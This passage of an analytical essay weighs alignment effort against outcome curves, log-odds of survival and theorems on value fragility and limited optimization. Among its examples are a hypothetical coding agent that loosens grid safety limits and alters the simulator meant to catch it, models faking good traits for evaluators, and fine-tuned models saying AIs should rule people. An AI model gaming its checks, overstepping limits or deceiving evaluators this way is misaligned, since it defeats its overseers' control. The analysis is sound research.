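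An outcome curve with a dip can represent this. Suppose a shortfall of one unit is worth −0.5, which is worse than an empty world, and larger shortfalls are worth 0. With the original credences, the third unit of effort gains 45 points at level 3, where it turns a near miss into a success, and loses 12.5 points at level 4, where it turns a complete failure into a near miss. The net gain is 32.5 points, slightly more than on the step. For the pessimist, the gain and the loss are both 15 points, so the third unit is worth nothing, and it would do harm if they had any more credence in level 4.

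Gloor suggests first solving the problems that lead to the worst near misses, so that later progress is unlikely to end in one. How much weight this suggestion deserves depends partly on values. Gloor writes for people who care most about preventing suffering. Someone who cares mainly about whether humanity survives might see no dip in the curve, because some near misses would leave people alive.

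### Work that only makes failure less bad

Other work leaves the shortfall as it is and tries to improve the outcome if alignment fails. It raises the outcome curve at some or all shortfalls. Gloor calls such measures "fail-safe", meaning that if control fails, the AI causes less suffering than it would have without them. One of his proposals is a backup goal, simpler and less ambitious than the main one, which takes over if the main goal doesn't meet certain safety criteria. The developers would have to choose criteria that people with different values could accept, and make sure the switch happens at the right moment.

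He argues that this kind of work may be easier than full alignment because many more outcomes would count as success. In his view, a good outcome requires that the right people build the first superintelligence, work out what its values should be, find a way to give it those values, and avoid a long list of technical failures. Steering away from the worst outcomes does not require succeeding at every one of these.

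*Project Ideas* (2024), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, discusses which traits people would want in an AI that had escaped their control. An AI without spite would not go out of its way to frustrate what others want. An AI with a little concern for people might leave them a small share of the available resources instead of killing them. The proposed research would study how training data, prompts and training methods shape a model's "personality", in order to favour better traits. If corrigibility turns out to be an unnatural property that training can hardly produce, while the absence of spite is easy to produce, this research would be useful in worlds where alignment is too hard. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI* presents a related idea, that some traits with morally good results could be about as easy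 to train as obedience.

To compare the two kinds of work, suppose one unit of effort can either reduce the shortfall by one unit or put a floor of 0.2 under every failure, so that any outcome worth less than 0.2 becomes worth 0.2. The table, which is again illustrative, gives the gain from each choice under the original credences and under the pessimist's.

| Curve (illustration) | Less shortfall, original credences | Floor, original credences | Less shortfall, pessimist | Floor, pessimist |
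|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 30 | 14 | 10 | 18 |
| Fragile | 29.2 | 10.4 | 12.2 | 16.2 |
| Linear | 17.5 | 0 | 22.5 | 0 |
| Tolerant | 11.3 | 0 | 25 | 0 |

With the original credences, reducing the shortfall is better than adding the floor, whichever curve is right. The pessimist should prefer the floor if the step or fragile curve is right, because failure is then both likely and nearly total. On the linear and tolerant curves, the floor helps no one, because every failure in the example is already worth at least 0.25.

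The step row shows that the threshold model's reason for ignoring hard worlds applies only to work that reduces the shortfall. A floor helps in every failed world, including those that no realistic effort could save. On a step, its gain is the floor's height times the chance of failure. The original planner has a 70% chance of failure, so a floor would have to be worth 0.43 to match the 30 points from a smaller shortfall. The pessimist has a 90% chance of failure and only 10 points to match, so a floor of 0.11 is enough.

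These results depend on what the backup work achieves. If, instead of setting a floor, it closed a tenth of the gap to full value in every failed world, it would gain 7 points on the step, 6.6 on the fragile curve, 3.1 on the linear one and 1.6 on the tolerant one. A unit of shortfall work gains more than this on every curve, and the same holds for the pessimist. Even a floor of 0.2 may be too high. In the case Forethought describes, the AI uses most of the universe for its own ends, and someone who measures the future by the amount of resources people put to good use would value what is left at almost nothing.

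The two kinds of work also reduce each other's value. With a floor of 0.2, success improves on failure by 0.8 instead of 1, so on the step the third unit of shortfall work gains 24 points instead of 30. In practice, people may not always have to choose between the two. Forethought points out that studying how training shapes personality might also reveal training methods that often produce corrigible behaviour, which would reduce the shortfall.

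Backup work may do less well in hard worlds than the floor suggests. The better traits would have to last after people had lost control, and developers can't rehearse that situation with a real model. Forethought acknowledges that it is unclear whether ordinary fine-tuning would carry over that far, and that models might fake good traits if they knew what evaluators were looking for. These problems are also part of what makes alignment hard, so the floor is more likely to fail in worlds where alignment fails.

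It is also unclear which traits are better. Forethought lists diminishing returns to resources as a desirable trait, because an AI that gains less from each extra resource may deal more peacefully with others. Gloor worries about AIs that are too easily satisfied. An AI that wants only to protect a single paperclip would have enormous resources left over for research and simulations, which might contain minds that suffer. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would have less to spare. He concludes that people should steer away from paperclip protectors, though he concedes they may be easier to compromise with. So the same change in an AI could make failure better by one argument and worse by the other.

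### Counting progress in log-odds

People who think failure is very likely have also defended further work without appealing to partial outcomes. In April 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was almost certain to fail at alignment, and suggested judging a project by how much it adds to the log-odds of survival. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of survival divided by the chance of failure. With logarithms to base 2, one bit of progress doubles the odds.

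Yudkowsky chose this unit because of what he called the "logistic success curve", an S-shaped curve that shows how the chance of survival rises as the world's preparations improve. It is nearly flat at the bottom, steep around 50% and nearly flat again at the top. He placed humanity in the "basement" of the curve, where even a project that doubles the chance of survival leaves it near 0%. Plotted in log-odds, the curve becomes a straight line, and the same project adds one bit wherever humanity starts. He called this kind of progress dying with more "dignity".

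In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish (2022) accepts the goal of maximising log-odds but finds the slogan "die with dignity" demoralising. Ladish's alternative comes from the card game Magic, where players who are losing badly look for their "outs", the cards that could still win them the game, and play as if those cards were coming. One reader objected that card players know what their outs are, while nobody knows all the ways in which alignment might still succeed. Another defended "dignity" as a practical test, because people may still be able to tell which of two plans is more dignified when every plan seems to leave the chance of survival at 0%.

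Yudkowsky had a warning that also applies to the threshold model's advice to concentrate on worlds where the problem is only slightly too hard. He thought that people who reason this way keep making convenient assumptions. Each time they meet an unpleasant fact, they decide that they are doomed if it is true, so they may as well assume it isn't. If a planner makes three independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, the world they are planning for has a probability of 0.8%. Yudkowsky expected the surviving worlds to be ones where people had worked on the problem as it really looked, and were then well placed to use unexpected luck.

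### Why one bit might be worth the same everywhere

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed with most of Yudkowsky's factual claims but liked the unit, and gave a short derivation of it. Suppose that alignment succeeds if the quality of the research exceeds some threshold T. Nobody can predict the quality exactly, so it has a probability distribution around a mean m. Christiano assumes a logistic distribution, which looks like a bell curve with slightly thicker tails, and he assumes that more research raises the mean. If s measures how spread out the distribution is, then

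chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(m − T)/s))

odds of success = exp((m − T)/s)

log-odds of success = (m − T)/s

Raising m by one unit adds 1/s to the log-odds (in natural logarithms), whatever the value of T. Two people who disagree completely about how hard alignment is can therefore agree on how much a piece of research raises the log-odds.

Christiano gives the example of a breakthrough that lets people understand what a model knows even where its concepts are alien to them. For someone like him, who starts from a 20% risk of doom, it might cut the risk to 10%. For someone who starts from 99%, as he supposes Yudkowsky might, it might cut the risk to 98%. The odds of survival rise by a factor of 2.25 in the first case, from 4:1 to 9:1, and by a factor of 2.02 in the second, from 1:99 to 2:98. The breakthrough adds about one bit in both cases, so the real disagreement is about how likely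 people are to fail anyway.

A reader compared this to opening a combination lock without knowing how many dials it has. Learning that the first digit is 3 gives about 3.3 bits of progress, whether the lock has three dials or ten. But log-odds don't reflect the fact that a lock with nine of its ten dials set correctly is still shut. Christiano's model likewise assigns no value to research that comes close to T without reaching it.

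The derivation depends heavily on the logistic distribution. With a normal distribution, which has thinner tails, the same improvement would be worth more bits the further below the threshold people are, and with much thicker tails it would be worth fewer. Nobody has shown that the gain from alignment research is constant, although that is a convenient assumption.

### Why bits are the wrong thing to maximise

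Christiano's breakthrough is worth about one bit in both cases, but it saves the world with a probability of 10% in one and 1% in the other. One bit raises a 50% chance of success by about 17 percentage points, a 1% chance by about 1 point, and a 0.1% chance by about 0.1 points, and expected value depends on these points. The slope of the S-shaped curve is p(1 − p)/s, where p is now the chance of success, so the curve is steepest at 50%. The log-odds model therefore agrees with the threshold model that effort counts most in the middle. Yudkowsky wrote that he had worked hardest when the chance of survival seemed to be around 50%, because the curve was steeper there.

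The S-shaped curve can replace v in the general formula. A 10% chance of full value has the same expected value as a guaranteed tenth of full value, so the integral is the same whether luck or partial success makes the curve smooth. But the cause affects what a planner should do. If it is luck, a planner in a hard world should look for long shots, whereas partial success gives steady improvements some value even if no long shot succeeds.

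The comments on Yudkowsky's proposal include a case in which maximising log-odds leads to the wrong choice. One option gives an even chance of a 0.1% or 1% survival probability, which comes to 0.55% overall. The other gives 0.5%. The first option is better, but its average log-odds are lower, equivalent to a survival probability of about 0.32%. For the same reason, someone who maximises average log-odds might refuse to find out whether the situation is good or bad, since the answer would spread the probabilities out.

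Yudkowsky replied that the long-run goal is indeed to raise the probability of survival, and that log-odds are a guide for the short run. He compared this to a gambler who bets a fraction of his money each time, instead of staking everything on a slightly favourable bet, because he expects more chances later. Ten bits would raise a survival probability of 0.1% to about 50%, but the comparison works only if people expect many more chances to gain bits. A researcher who gains one bit and thinks the other nine will never come has raised the probability by a tenth of a percentage point, and should compare that with whatever else the same effort could have achieved.

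Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) works out what happens when people are unsure where on the curve they are. It starts from a note by Cotton-Barratt and asks how easily people could influence whether a surviving civilisation goes on to reach a mostly great future. A campaigner may give a bill an even chance of passing because the councillors are undecided, or because the mayor has made up his mind and nobody knows which way. Lobbying seems much more useful in the first situation. If one unit of effort adds α to the log-odds, and p is the uncertain chance that the good outcome happens by default, then

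expected gain in probability = α × (average p × (1 − average p) − variance of p)

The gain is 0.25α for a campaigner who is certain that the chance is 50%, but only about 0.01α for one who gives equal credence to 1% and 99%, even though the average chance is the same. Forethought's best guess is that the chance of a mostly great future is probably close to zero but might be high. This uncertainty reduces the expected gain from work on the quality of the future by about 60%. The reduction is smaller for work on survival, where there is more evidence, so accounting for uncertainty makes that work look about twice as good relative to work on the future's quality.

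All this assumes that α is the same in easy and hard worlds, as Forethought acknowledges. That assumption is questionable for alignment, since a hard world may be hard because research makes little progress there. In that case α would be smallest where p is lowest, and hard worlds would deserve even less weight than the formula implies.

### Whether people are at the bottom of the curve

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, accepted the curve but denied that humanity is stuck at the bottom of it. In 2023 he put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at more than 10% even if the field of safety research stopped growing and had no surprising insights. He thought the first AIs with roughly human abilities might be easy to align. They could then greatly outnumber misaligned ones and help with further alignment research, or demonstrate the danger clearly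 enough that governments would impose strict standards. Karnofsky granted that each step could fail, and he guessed that training methods would become riskier as developers relied more on rewarding AIs for results.

His general reason was that successful human projects often look messy up close. A mosquito net with holes in it may still prevent malaria. This argument is about the chance of success and doesn't require partial success to have any value. If it is right, the difficulty is lower than a perfectionist would think, and some worlds that seem hard are of middling difficulty.

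Someone who thinks only a miracle can help will try to buy time and find exceptionally brilliant researchers. Karnofsky, by contrast, thought many ordinary measures would improve the odds, including better security, monitoring, standards and public communication, and that the situation was in the range where marginal effort is most valuable.

A more recent estimate falls between the two. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* guesses that the work on alignment is about 10–20% done and does not look on track to be finished in time. Its author wants the field to grow at more than twice its present rate. If this is right, we are in a world where alignment is hard. If outcomes are a step function of alignment, the extra growth is valuable only because it might close the whole gap, or because the gap might be smaller than the author thinks. If outcomes improve linearly with alignment, finishing 60%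 of the work instead of 40% would be worthwhile even though the rest was never done.

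## Whether a small misalignment causes a small loss

The step and the fragile curve both imply that a nearly aligned system would leave people with nearly nothing. The usual argument for this is that human value is fragile. In the 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky claimed that a future would contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals shaping it came reliably and in detail from human morals. In one of his examples, a mind that shares every human value except the wish to avoid boredom might find the best experience there is and repeat it until the end of time. He has also compared getting 90% of human values right to dialling nine of the ten digits in a phone number, which doesn't connect the caller to someone 90% like the person they wanted.

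Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, defines the claim more carefully, as the claim that slightly different value systems tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimization. The condition of extreme optimization matters because an ordinary person who never got bored would be unusual but wouldn't threaten the future. The definition isn't specific to AI, so if it is true, it also applies to two people whose values differ slightly, and a future built on one person's ideals might look nearly worthless to the other. Someone who finds that hard to believe should either doubt the general claim or think that people's values are much closer to each other than an AI's would be to any of theirs.

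In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky say they don't. They think competent developers could in principle build an AI with some tolerance for error, so that imperfect alignment could still lead to an excellent future. But they expect partial alignment to end in catastrophe, because an AI may act nicely 95% of the time today for many reasons that won't make it treat people well later. They think researchers can learn a lot from weak AIs, but that those AIs will differ in many critical ways from the first ones powerful enough to cause irreversible harm. Their view corresponds to an outcome curve that is flat for very small shortfalls in alignment and then drops steeply, with present methods well past the drop.

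Some flaws are provably harmless, however. The discussion thread *On the fragility of values* considers an AI that maximises U + W, where U contains everything people value and W is some alien concern. If W can never be worth more than one unit, the AI gives up at most one unit of U for it, so the resulting world is good as long as one unit is a small loss. On this argument, values are fragile while someone is trying to define them, but fairly robust once the complete definition is in the AI's objective. A reply in the thread adds that a world can contain plenty of something that nobody maximises, such as carbon dioxide, and that leaving out something people value only as a means to other things would do no harm.

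The size of the loss depends on the kind of error. An AI's values could omit something, give things the wrong weights, or be badly wrong about a few situations.

### Leaving something out

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) formulates an extreme version, in which pursuing virtually any goal far enough would lead to human extinction. Existing theorems are about losses of value in general, which need not include extinction.

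*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a human who gives a robot an objective. The state of the world consists of L numerical attributes, and the human prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point raising one attribute means lowering another. The robot's objective is a proxy that includes only J of the attributes, where J is less than L.

Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective has fallen to its lowest possible level. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it, spend the freed resources on an attribute in its objective, and score higher, so it would not have settled yet.

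Their main example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of these four amounts, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If the proxy contains only revenue and engagement, true value rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same eventually happens with every other pair of attributes.

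How far it falls depends on how low the missing attributes can go. If none of them can drop below zero, the robot ends up with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and nothing else, for a total of 14.1, compared with a best possible total of 20, with 5 of each attribute. The designers still get 71% of the best outcome, even though the proxy leaves out half of what they care about. Under the same assumptions, a proxy with J of the L attributes always preserves √(J/L) of the best total, so one with nine out of ten would preserve 95%. If the attributes multiply instead of adding up, a single zero makes the whole product zero. Yudkowsky's boredom example works this way, since endless repetition is supposed to ruin everything else that is good about the experience.

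The second theorem in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives conditions under which true value eventually falls below any chosen level, however the robot optimizes. One condition, compactness, roughly means that continuing to change the world in a single direction eventually leads to a state that is impossible or very bad. The other is that at least one missing attribute can fall low enough. In the example, if diversity and well-being could each fall to −10, and this freed few extra resources for the other two attributes, the total would be about −6 instead of 14.

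### How much an omission costs

The philosopher Sven Neth criticises both conditions in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026). In one simple case, there are two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y), and true value is x + y. Neither attribute can fall below zero, and limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y at or below 20. An AI that cares only about happiness ends up with x at 4.25 and y at zero, for a true value of 4.25. If the world started with 2 of each, this is a slight improvement on 4. The compactness condition holds, but the AI does no harm overall because beauty can't fall below zero, so the condition is too weak to guarantee a loss.

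It is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. There may well be a limit to how bad things can get, and people would still be right to worry about proxies. Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires that at least one attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum in the best feasible states. If this holds, an AI that fully optimizes the proxy can't reach the best state. Actual Balance requires that some missing attribute is above its minimum today, and that every feasible world in which it is at its minimum would be worse than today's. If this holds, full optimization leaves people worse off than when they started. In his example, a university department rewards its members for the number of papers they publish, but no number of papers could make up for all of them being insignificant.

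Both conditions seem plausible for something as broad as human value, but they guarantee only that some value is lost. Neth measures how far the value the proxy delivers falls below two baselines: the best feasible value (ideal proxy loss) and today's value (actual proxy loss). In the happiness example, the best feasible value is 6.64, with 3.32 of each attribute, so the ideal loss is about 2.4. The actual loss is 1.75 if the world started with 3 of each attribute, and −0.25, a gain, if it started with 2. An argument for the fragile curve must show that nearly all value is lost, which neither condition implies.

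These results also concern only where optimization ends, so they don't show how long a proxy remains useful. Neth grants that optimizing proxies sometimes makes things better in the short run. He also points out that the model covers only proxies that omit attributes, whereas a proxy might include every attribute but combine them too simply, for example by weighting two of them equally because nobody knows the right weights.

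### Including everything with the wrong weights

Proxies of this kind can fail too. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies AIs that want more of every attribute people want, but trade them off at different rates than people do. A state is on the frontier if no attribute can rise without another falling. The paper proves that when the feasible states are bounded, some such AI will drive human value down to a given level or lower if and only if some point on the frontier is that bad for humans. In the paper's example, a restaurant's AI cares about the number of meals and customer satisfaction. On some weightings, it will cook as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

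The theorem identifies the worst such AI, but a slightly wrong weighting may do very little damage. In Neth's happiness example, the correct weights are one half each. We can work out what an AI would do if it gave happiness a larger weight w and beauty the remaining 1 − w:

| Weight on happiness | Happiness | Beauty | True value | Share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 | 100% |
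| 0.6 | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 | 99% |
| 0.7 | 3.81 | 2.58 | 6.39 | 96% |
| 0.8 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 | 78% |
| 0.95 or more | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | 64% |

This AI optimizes without limit, yet a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.5 loses only 1% of the value. The loss starts slowly because the frontier is curved, so each further gain in happiness requires giving up more beauty than the last. With a straight frontier, the loss comes all at once. Suppose that two attributes may add up to at most 10 and that people value the first twice as much as the second. They would choose 10 of the first, worth 20. An AI that gives the first any weight above one half makes the same choice. If the weight is slightly below one half, the AI switches entirely to the second attribute, and people get a value of only 10. The correct weight is two thirds, so a small error causes no loss.

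Cross and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends heavily on the shape of the feasible region. A wrongly weighted AI can bring about the worst feasible state only if that state is neither better in every respect nor worse in every respect than any other feasible state. They consider this possible but not very natural.

### Being wrong about a few situations

In the paper's other two models, training guarantees that an AI's values agree with human values in all but a small share of possible world states, where they can be completely wrong. The developers then deploy the AI. A set of values counts as catastrophic if pursuing it with ever more optimization power, by any method, drives human value down to the lowest level it has in any possible state.

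The simplest version has a finite number of states, N, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best imaginable outcome. The training guarantee limits the share of states on which the AI and people disagree to at most β. Theorem 4.1 shows that if people care which state they end up in and regard none as perfect, catastrophic values can satisfy this guarantee if and only if β is at least 1/N, so only a guarantee of complete agreement rules them out.

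The paper illustrates this with an AI that controls two railway switches. Two trains are approaching a junction. Unnecessary turns slow them down, but if both trains turn, they crash.

| Final state | Human value | AI's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The AI agrees with people about three of the four states, including which of those three is best, but it will still choose the crash. Each added switch doubles the number of states, so 20 switches would give more than a million, and an error about just one of them could be enough to lead to the same outcome.

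Theorem 4.2 covers people who regard some states as perfect, provided that they assign at least three different values overall. Catastrophic values can then pass if and only if β is at least (M + 1)/N, where M is the number of perfect states. The AI would have to be wrong about the worst state and about every perfect state, since it might otherwise settle on a perfect one. The more states people regard as perfect, the more states the AI must be wrong about before its values count as catastrophic. If 1% of all states are perfect, it must be wrong about more than 1%. This guarantee is weaker than it looks, because values that aren't catastrophic by this definition can still lead to the crash. If the AI gives the crash a value of 1 but also recognises a perfect state, some ways of optimizing would lead to the perfect state and others to the crash.

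Theorem 5.1 extends the first result to continuous worlds, where a state might consist of the positions of many atoms. The test now checks that the AI's values rarely differ from human values by more than some tolerance. Some catastrophic set of values passes no matter how strict the tolerance is or how rare the allowed exceptions are. Cross and colleagues construct one by adding a very thin spike to human values at the worst possible state, so that the AI ranks that state highest. A thin enough spike will almost never show up in testing.

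The theorem doesn't show whether training would ever produce such a spike. Cross and colleagues call their construction not particularly natural, and they expect the most natural values that pass a strict test to be well aligned. To estimate how likely a catastrophe is, one would need a probability for each set of values that training might produce. Cross and colleagues suggest giving simpler sets a higher probability, because machine learning seems to favour simple functions. But simplicity depends on the language used to describe the functions, so the choice of language alone can make the probability of a particular spike as large or as small as one likes.

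Even if a real system's learned values change too gradually to contain thin spikes, random tests can still miss wide regions when the world has many dimensions. A region that spans half the range of each of 100 dimensions contains less than one part in 10^30 of the whole space, so random tests would almost certainly never find it.

A test that limited the size of the worst error would be much more reassuring. If the AI's values never differ from human values by more than ε in any state, the state it ranks highest is at most 2ε worse for people than the best one, because the AI can be wrong by at most ε about each of the two states. This holds even under unlimited optimization. The pessimistic theorems allow rare errors to be as large as possible, and people can't check the worst error by sampling.

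### How much designers would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) come closer to a claim about what would usually happen. They ask how much information about human preferences an objective must contain for a very capable AI to maximise it safely. A consequentialist objective scores outcomes, such as a cured disease, rather than actions, such as copying what a doctor did.

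They compare two kinds of ignorance. An AI that acts without knowing anything about its environment or its designer's wishes is useless but harmless, like a robot with random controls that falls over. An AI that knows its environment very well but pursues an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world into something people don't want. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the levels these two AIs reach. The two levels resemble the baseline and orthogonal values in their *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. In one of their examples, a coding agent that manages an electricity grid has to reduce the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and changes the simulator that is supposed to catch such behaviour.

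In the simplest version of the model, each outcome is either safe or unsafe. Let s be the share of outcomes that are safe, t the required chance of a safe outcome, and a the chance that a capable AI could bring about any particular outcome at all. Then

information needed ≥ (1/a) × [t log(t/s) + (1 − t) log((1 − t)/(1 − s))]

with logarithms to base 2, so that the result is in bits. The bracket grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/a is there because the designer can't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so the objective must rank a long list of safe alternatives correctly. For the grid, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one safe outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of entries, which is clearly too much.

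The lower limit depends heavily on the inputs. Suppose that one outcome in a thousand is safe, that a safe outcome is required half the time, and that any particular outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable. The bracket is then about 4 bits and the lower limit is half a gigabyte, which is small by the standards of today's training data, though meeting the limit doesn't guarantee safety. So the result depends on safe outcomes being extraordinarily rare, as they are if an outcome is a full record of everything the AI will ever observe.

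Its most doubtful assumption is that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Someone who knows that one train crash is bad can usually infer that the next one is bad too. Marklund and colleagues address this by grouping outcomes with the same value into classes, and argue that the list could still need millions or billions of classes. But they still assume that the values of different classes are independent, and leave more realistic kinds of generalization to future work. They also note that companies usually stop training early and then deploy a fixed model, which may not maximise any objective.

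### Limiting optimization

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that an AI's goal will inevitably differ somewhat from the intended one, because developers can't specify exactly what they want and training doesn't produce a system that pursues exactly what they specified. The paper assumes that capable AIs with very different goals would seek similar means, such as power, and concludes that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization.

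Marklund and colleagues prove that such a limit can help. They suppose that the AI chooses its policy, a rule for how to act, at random from a probability distribution P. In place of an AI that simply maximises the proxy, they consider one that chooses P to maximise

λ × (expected proxy reward) − (distance of P from P₀)

where P₀ is a distribution over harmless, uninformed policies and λ is the optimization pressure. With λ near zero the AI sticks to P₀, and with a very large λ it behaves like an ordinary maximiser. They show that however little information about human preferences the designer can provide, there is some proxy and some λ for which the AI does better than P₀. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It requires that some of the harmless policies turn out better than others. Like the pessimistic theorems, it shows only that something exists. It doesn't show how designers could find the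 right proxy and λ, or that the improvement would be large.

Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor introduced in 2016, are another way to limit optimization. Cross and colleagues describe them as selecting an action from the top fraction q of possible actions instead of the best one. If the choice within that fraction is random, a quantilizer picks any given action at most 1/q times as often as a random choice from all possible actions would. So if random actions rarely cause harm, a quantilizer with a moderate q will rarely cause harm either.

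For example, suppose an AI can choose between 10,000 plans. Nearly all are as good as they look, with values spread evenly from 0 to 100. A few flawed plans get the highest scores on the AI's proxy but are worth nothing. The table gives the average true value of the chosen plan.

| Flawed plans | Best-scoring plan | Random plan from the top 1% | Random plan from the top 10% | Random plan from all |
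|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99.5 | 95.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 98.5 | 94.9 | 50.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 89.6 | 94.1 | 50.0 |
| 50 | 0 | 49.9 | 90.5 | 49.8 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 86.0 | 49.5 |

The maximiser does better only when developers remove the last flawed plan. For the 1% quantilizer, each flawed plan they remove adds about one point, although with more than 100 flawed plans even this limited optimizer gets nothing. A 10% quantilizer can tolerate many more flawed plans, but it loses 5 points when there are none.

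Repeated decisions bring back much of the danger. If one plan is flawed, the 1% quantilizer has a 1% chance of choosing it each time. If the result is irreversible, the chance that it has occurred after 100 independent decisions is 63%. That chance is about 10% for the 10% quantilizer and about 1% for a completely random choice. Quantilizing therefore protects much better when an AI makes a few large decisions than when it runs a company every day.

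### Correcting the objective along the way

People could also let an AI optimize for a while and then change its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this works in their model if the human always chooses the right attributes for the proxy. The human chooses them by sensitivity, which is the value an attribute adds per unit of resources it uses. Suppose the proxy contains the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, the AI leaves the others unchanged, and the human updates the proxy often enough. The AI then keeps shifting resources from where they add the least value to where they add the most, and the world approaches the best feasible state.

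Neth objects that people use proxies because they can't measure everything they care about, yet this method requires them to measure the sensitivity of every attribute. He suggests a less demanding method called "chill optimization", in which people only have to notice whether things are getting better or worse, and stop the AI if they get worse. This won't necessarily lead to the best state, and things might get worse immediately, but people avoid the long decline that comes from optimizing a bad proxy to the end. Both methods assume that the AI accepts correction, and chill optimization also requires the damage to become visible while people can still reverse it.

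### Why developers might remove the limit

Limits on optimization also limit what an AI can achieve. Marklund and colleagues list reducing risk without sacrificing capability as an open problem. A company in a competitive market has a reason to loosen the limit, especially if it judges its AI by the same proxy that the AI optimizes. On that proxy, the 10% quantilizer in the example scores about 95, the 1% quantilizer 99.5 and the maximiser 100, even when the maximiser's plan is worthless.

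The incentive to limit an AI varies. A grid operator that would have to pay for a blackout may accept a less efficient AI, but a company has much less reason to pay for protection against a rare disaster that would mostly harm others. If one developer can cause such a disaster alone, limits on everyone else's AIs may not prevent it. The slope in the table therefore describes the outcome for a whole society only if nearly every powerful AI has a limit. Otherwise, a small misalignment in the least cautious developer's AI may still cause a disaster for everyone.

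### Which outcome curve each assumption supports

| Assumption about the AI and its values | Outcome curve it supports |
|---|---|
| It omits some attributes, value requires all of them, and optimization is unlimited | A step |
| It omits some attributes, value is their sum, and none can fall below zero | A gentle decline |
| It omits some attributes, and these can fall very low | A step, possibly to below zero |
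| It includes everything with slightly wrong weights, and the frontier is curved | Nearly flat close to success, then steeper |
| It includes everything with wrong weights, and the frontier is straight | Flat, then a cliff at some distance from success |
| It is never wrong by more than a small amount in any state | A loss at most proportional to the largest error |
| It is badly wrong in a few states, and optimization is unlimited | A step, if training produces such errors |
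| It is badly wrong in a few states, and optimization is limited | A slope, then flat once there are too many errors |

The value of effort depends heavily on which of the first two rows applies. Suppose there are four attributes, as in the recommendation example, and each unit of missing effort leaves one out. If value is the sum of the attributes and none can fall below zero, outcomes with shortfalls of 0, 1, 2 and 3 units are worth 1, 0.87, 0.71 and 0.5. With the original credences over the five levels of difficulty, the third unit of effort then adds about 11 points, 64% of which come from levels 4 and 5. If the attributes multiply, it adds 30 points, all from level 3.

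The argument that a small misalignment causes a large loss is strongest if an AI maximises a fixed objective with enormous power and nobody can correct it. Even then, the argument requires either that the attributes missing from the objective are indispensable or very bad to lose, or that training leaves large errors where nobody looks. The argument is much weaker for AIs that optimise less hard or accept correction, and partial progress on the values of those AIs can be worth something long before the work is complete.

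This also affects which work to do first. If 50 of the 10,000 plans are flawed, finding and removing 49 of them gains nothing as long as the AI picks the plan with the highest score. Making it choose at random from the top 10% would raise the value of a single decision from 0 to about 90, even if none of the flawed plans had been found.

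## What present AI models show about degrees of misalignment

The theorems about proxies mostly describe an AI that maximises a fixed objective, and nobody knows how closely future systems will fit that description. But researchers can measure whether misalignment in today's models grows and shrinks gradually as training changes. It is much less clear whether the results apply at all to models powerful enough to take control.

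### How bad behaviour spreads from narrow training

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. For example, the fine-tuned model said that AIs should rule over people.

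How far the misalignment spread depended on what the examples implied about the assistant. When the user in each example asked for insecure code for a security class, training on the same code caused no broad misalignment. The degree of misalignment also depended on the variety of the data. With the same number of training steps, a model that saw fewer distinct examples became less misaligned.

Within a single training run, the change can be more sudden. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters. They found what they call a phase transition, a short stretch of training in which the model's internal changes took a new direction and its behaviour shifted.

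Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the damage from narrow training is also much worse on some questions than on others. A model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training helped to predict how badly it would answer afterwards. They also tried different learning schedules to get a model that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong example.

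The 20% in the first experiment is an average over a few questions that the researchers chose, and a different set would give a different figure. It would therefore be wrong to call the model 80% aligned.

### Partial remedies for reward hacking

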